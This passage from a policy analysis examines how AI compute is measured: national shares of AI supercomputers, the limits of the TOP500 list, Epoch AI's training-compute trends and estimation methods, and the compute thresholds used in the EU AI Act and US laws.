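The researchers calculated performance by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's advertised peak at the low precisions that AI uses. Across 470 systems, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, all prominent in traditional supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is still broadly representative but acknowledge that reporting is uneven. Google, for example, discloses little about where it uses its own chips, which would make the American share too low. Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but the researchers report that this has not affected their coverage.

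If the sample covers 15% of capacity, the true American share would be below half only if the United States hosted less than 46% of the computing performance missing from the sample, compared with 75% of the performance in it. A difference that large seems unlikely, so the finding that most AI supercomputer capacity was in the United States is fairly safe. The exact shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, are much less certain.

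Ownership changed even more than location. Companies' share of performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. In the TOP500, by contrast, the number of industrial machines fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 in November 2026, according to 东方财富网, and only two of the 28 new machines it identified were industrial. A government that relied on the list would wrongly conclude that companies were falling behind public research.

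Epoch AI later estimated that five large American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure measures ownership, so it cannot update the 75% figure, which measures location.

### Compute divides and national reviews

The OECD proposed using the TOP500 as a proxy for compute divides. It argued that supercomputers increasingly run AI work, so a gap in supercomputers could reveal a gap between countries that can build complex models and those that cannot. It observed that emerging economies were sparsely represented on the November 2022 list.

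At Eagle's speed per chip, a country could now enter the TOP500 with about 73 H100s, which fit in ten servers. That is a small cluster by current standards, so a country with no entry probably has no large public research machine that its owner would want to publicize. But a private company there could own thousands of AI chips without submitting anything to the list. The TOP500 is therefore reasonable evidence of a divide in public scientific computing, but weak evidence of a divide in AI compute. It is weakest as evidence of the gap between companies and universities, because companies are the owners most likely to be missing.

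The government-commissioned Future of Compute review, published by an expert panel in 2023, cited Britain's TOP500 standing in its case for public investment. By the OECD's figures, Britain had 15 machines on the list in November 2022, or 3% of the total, and ranked sixth by number. The list was a fair basis for comparison because the review was largely about machines for researchers, which Britain and its European neighbours generally submit.

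A rank is still a bad target because it depends on which machines other countries submit. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, ranked 13th in June 2026 with 217 petaFLOP/s. It would have ranked 12th if China had kept LineShine off the list, but British researchers would have had the same machine. A review of this kind should give the machines' speed and the number of chips available to researchers, with the rank as background.

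A country that stops submitting machines can also lose ground in the Tortoise Media and Oxford Insights rankings, which drew on the same list.

### Reasons to keep the indicator

The best argument for using the TOP500 is its history, since no dataset of AI clusters has used the same method for nearly as long. According to IT-Online, the list began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, and the organisers compiled a second list later that year. The November 2026 edition was the 68th.

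The TOP500's organisers also publish each machine's site, owner, processor, year and result, so anyone can recalculate a national share or remove machines that seem irrelevant. Every machine has to solve the same kind of problem, whereas *Trends in AI Supercomputers* relies on often estimated chip counts and manufacturers' advertised speeds. The TOP500 is probably the better source for tracking public research computing in countries that still submit their machines.

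The OECD could make its charts more useful by using data already in the files to show public and industrial machines separately and to mark those with accelerators. In June 2026, 276 of the 500 machines had them. Removing the machines without accelerators would go too far, because one of them, LineShine, came fourth on the mixed-precision test. The blueprint also mentions grouping AI systems into broad performance classes, such as leadership-class and centre-class, instead of adding up their speeds. That would be less precise, but a government could see whether its researchers have one machine big enough for a large job or only several small ones.

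## Training-compute trends and the Epoch AI data

The size of the machine researchers need depends on the models they want to train. To show how that need has grown, the OECD's 2023 blueprint included two charts of training compute, both adapted from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Epoch AI's database, which grew out of that paper, now covers more than 3,700 models.

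### Three eras and the current trend

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" machine-learning systems from between 1952 and 2022 and measured how quickly training compute doubled. They found three trends:

| Trend | Models | Training compute, start to end | Doubling time (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 21.3 months (17–29) |
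| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010–22 | 72 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10²² FLOP | 5.7 months (4–9) |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–22 | 16 | 4 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP | 9.9 months (8–17) |

The paper's summary table ends the middle trend at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This looks like a misprint, because twelve years of doubling every 5.7 months would multiply compute by tens of millions, and the detailed results give 2 × 10²². The doubling time for the first era is 21.3 months in the table, 20 in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion, all within the range of uncertainty.

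The large-scale trend is the least certain. It rests on 16 models, which Sevilla and colleagues selected by intuition before justifying the choice statistically. They also warn that its slower growth may be noise. Earlier studies of overlapping periods had found doubling times of 3.4 months and of more than two years, which Sevilla and colleagues attribute to small samples and to treating all models as one trend.

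Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, is the better source for the current rate. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a public machine that can train a frontier model in three months today would need more than six years to train the frontier model of two years from now.

As of September 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. If the largest run had continued to grow fivefold a year, it would have exceeded 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to see it.

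### Two ways to estimate a training run

Many developers do not report their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. The method it prefers, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, is to count operations. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, another name for a weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes twice as many operations again, so the total is six per parameter per token:

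training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should include only the active ones.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

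Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 30–50% in large runs.

Epoch AI's *Records* applies both methods to Meta's Llama 2-70B. Meta used 1,720,320 hours of A100 time, which comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s and 40% utilisation. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more. The two estimates are close, but Llama 2 is unusually well documented. MedBERT's developers did not report the arithmetic precision used for their medical model, and this unknown alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

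If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores, using other models with known compute as a guide. This method overestimates compute for unusually efficient developers. Epoch AI tells users to leave these figures out of any study of how compute relates to performance, because the estimates already assume a relationship.

Epoch AI labels its records by uncertainty. It expects, with 90% probability, that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, 10 of a "Likely" one and about 31 of a "Speculative" one. GPT-4's estimate is labelled "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports. Errors of this size hardly affect a trend over seventy years, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two countries by their largest models.

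The OECD mistakenly gives these totals in operations per second. At its Linpack speed, LineShine alone could perform all the operations in the GPT-3 total in about 40 hours. But a government that compared the OECD's figure with the speed of its own supercomputer would conclude that it could never train such a model, because the figure, read as a speed, is 16,000 times that of the whole November 2026 TOP500 list.

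### Which models count, and for which country

Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance at the time, usually on a recognised benchmark;
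- historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

The database's FAQ still gives an older threshold of 1,000 citations, so two counts of notable models may differ only because of the definition. The cost criterion also rises with the cost of the most expensive model. This makes it harder for cheap models to qualify and could exaggerate growth in the average notable model's training compute. It should not affect the fivefold rate, which Epoch AI calculates from the five largest models at any time.

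Epoch AI's database assigns each model to the country of the organisation that developed it. If a Canadian company trains a model on rented chips in Texas, the model counts as Canadian, while the OECD's cloud indicator counts the data centre as American. A national chart based on Epoch AI's data therefore shows where developers are based, so a country could rank high without large data centres of its own.

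Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, based on where the chips are located. US developers accounted for over half of the known models above 10²³ FLOP in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The United States leads on both measures, but the two percentages are not comparable because the first is a share of computing power and the second is a share of models.

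Another problem with adding up training compute by country is that the largest models dominate the total. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, so a country that had trained 100 models of GPT-3's size would have only 6% of the total that Grok 4 alone gives the United States. Counting models instead would ignore their size, giving that country 100 and the United States one for Grok 4. Neither measure would help a government much in deciding how many chips to buy.

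### What the totals leave out

The database can include only models that developers have made public, and just 1,429 of the 3,731 models in *Records* have a figure for training compute. Companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and some leave models unannounced. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes three unreleased models that Anthropic built between August and November 2026.

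Readers also can't always tell how much of the training a figure includes. *Records* defines training compute as the initial training on large amounts of text plus later fine-tuning, but *Estimation* describes a separate fine-tuning column that is filled in for only 7% of models. The later stages now matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. A chart that omitted the later training would leave out much of what made o3 better.

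Companies also use compute for experiments, producing training data and running models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The final training run of any one model can only be a small part of the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, which would fill part of this gap in the data.

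Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes the later training stages. Some of the leading models of 2026 therefore took less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, so a country's largest training total is a poor guide to how good its models are.

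Vladimir Nesov replied to that post, pointing out that "most" does not rule out that the largest Claude models used more. He had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models and lowered the guess after the disclosure.

Countries may still need just as many chips. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) all use it. But governments will learn less about total demand from the size of the largest training run if companies use more of their compute elsewhere.

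### The case for public research compute

The OECD used its second chart to show that companies had overtaken universities in training large models. It mentioned the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers access to compute, as one response.

The chart classifies a model as industry if its authors have affiliations in both industry and academia. A model developed by eleven professors and one Google engineer would therefore count as industry. Sevilla and colleagues justified this by saying that mixed teams tend to use the company's machines. That is a sensible guess about who supplied the compute, but the rule understates how much of the research academics did. Epoch AI now has a separate category for collaborations in which each side supplies at least 30% of the authors. Industry's share could therefore be lower in a newer chart than in the OECD's solely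 because of the new category.

The gap probably does not depend on the rule. Purely academic teams count as academic under both versions, so the chart still shows how large their models were. Sevilla and colleagues also found that the large-scale models, which large corporations trained, needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as models on the existing trend.

It is less clear that the gap justifies public spending. A university with 1,000 A100s could repeat the training of Llama 2-70B in 72 days. At the same efficiency, training Grok 4 would take 127 years, or almost 13 years on chips ten times as fast. A programme like NAIRR would have to be enormous to match the leading companies, and much academic work, such as testing or adapting existing models, does not require compute on that scale.

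A better argument for public compute would start with research that academics cannot do now. In the OECD's 2022 survey, 52% of respondents reported difficulty getting enough AI compute, and 44% named cost as the main barrier. This is a little evidence of unmet need, though not all the respondents were academics. Canada's Digital Research Infrastructure Needs Assessment, which reviewed what researchers need, is a more useful model for a government deciding how much compute to buy.

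### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to identify models that need closer attention. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments delayed many obligations for high-risk systems, added prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. They left in place the duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, so the threshold appears to stand.

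President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that 30 may be too high if other companies have become more efficient too.

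Compute that grows fivefold a year takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. If the mix of large and small models stays the same, the number of models above the EU's threshold should reach any given level about 17 months before the number above a threshold ten times higher. That would mean around 80 models above the EU's threshold at the start of 2027. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the later DeepSeek-R1 as one model because both came from the same initial training run. A regulator that counted each version separately would list more models.

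For a model near the line, the uncertainty in the estimates matters. Suppose Epoch AI puts a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If its errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chances are as follows:

| Confidence label | 90% range for the true value | Chance that it is below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15% |
| Likely | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 31% |
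| Speculative | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 37% |

The law applies to a model's actual training compute, which the developer should know far better than Epoch AI does. Public estimates can help a regulator decide which developers to ask, but they are too imprecise to prove that a borderline model has exceeded the threshold.

McCandlish argues that the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold is no longer enough by itself because it can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish says rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their data.

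A threshold is easier to defend if regulators use it only to decide which models to examine first. Developers can calculate compute from their chips and schedule before training starts, but they can test a model's abilities only once they have something to test. A threshold also spares most developers further scrutiny. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, only 521 reach or may reach even 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's figure. Compute is also harder to manipulate than some alternatives. Kaplan warns, for example, that a developer could make a model's pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost.

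If the threshold is only a first filter, it should be fairly low, since examining a harmless model is a much smaller mistake than overlooking a dangerous one. That favours 10²⁵ over 10²⁶, provided the regulator has enough staff to examine the models above the threshold and some way to deal with dangerous models below it.

Epoch AI instead concludes from its projections that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. This conflicts with Anthropic's proposal only if both thresholds have the same purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few largest developers would have to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to capture a particular dangerous ability would have to fall as algorithms improve. The EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust the figure without new legislation, but the Commission would first have to decide which purpose the threshold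 serves.
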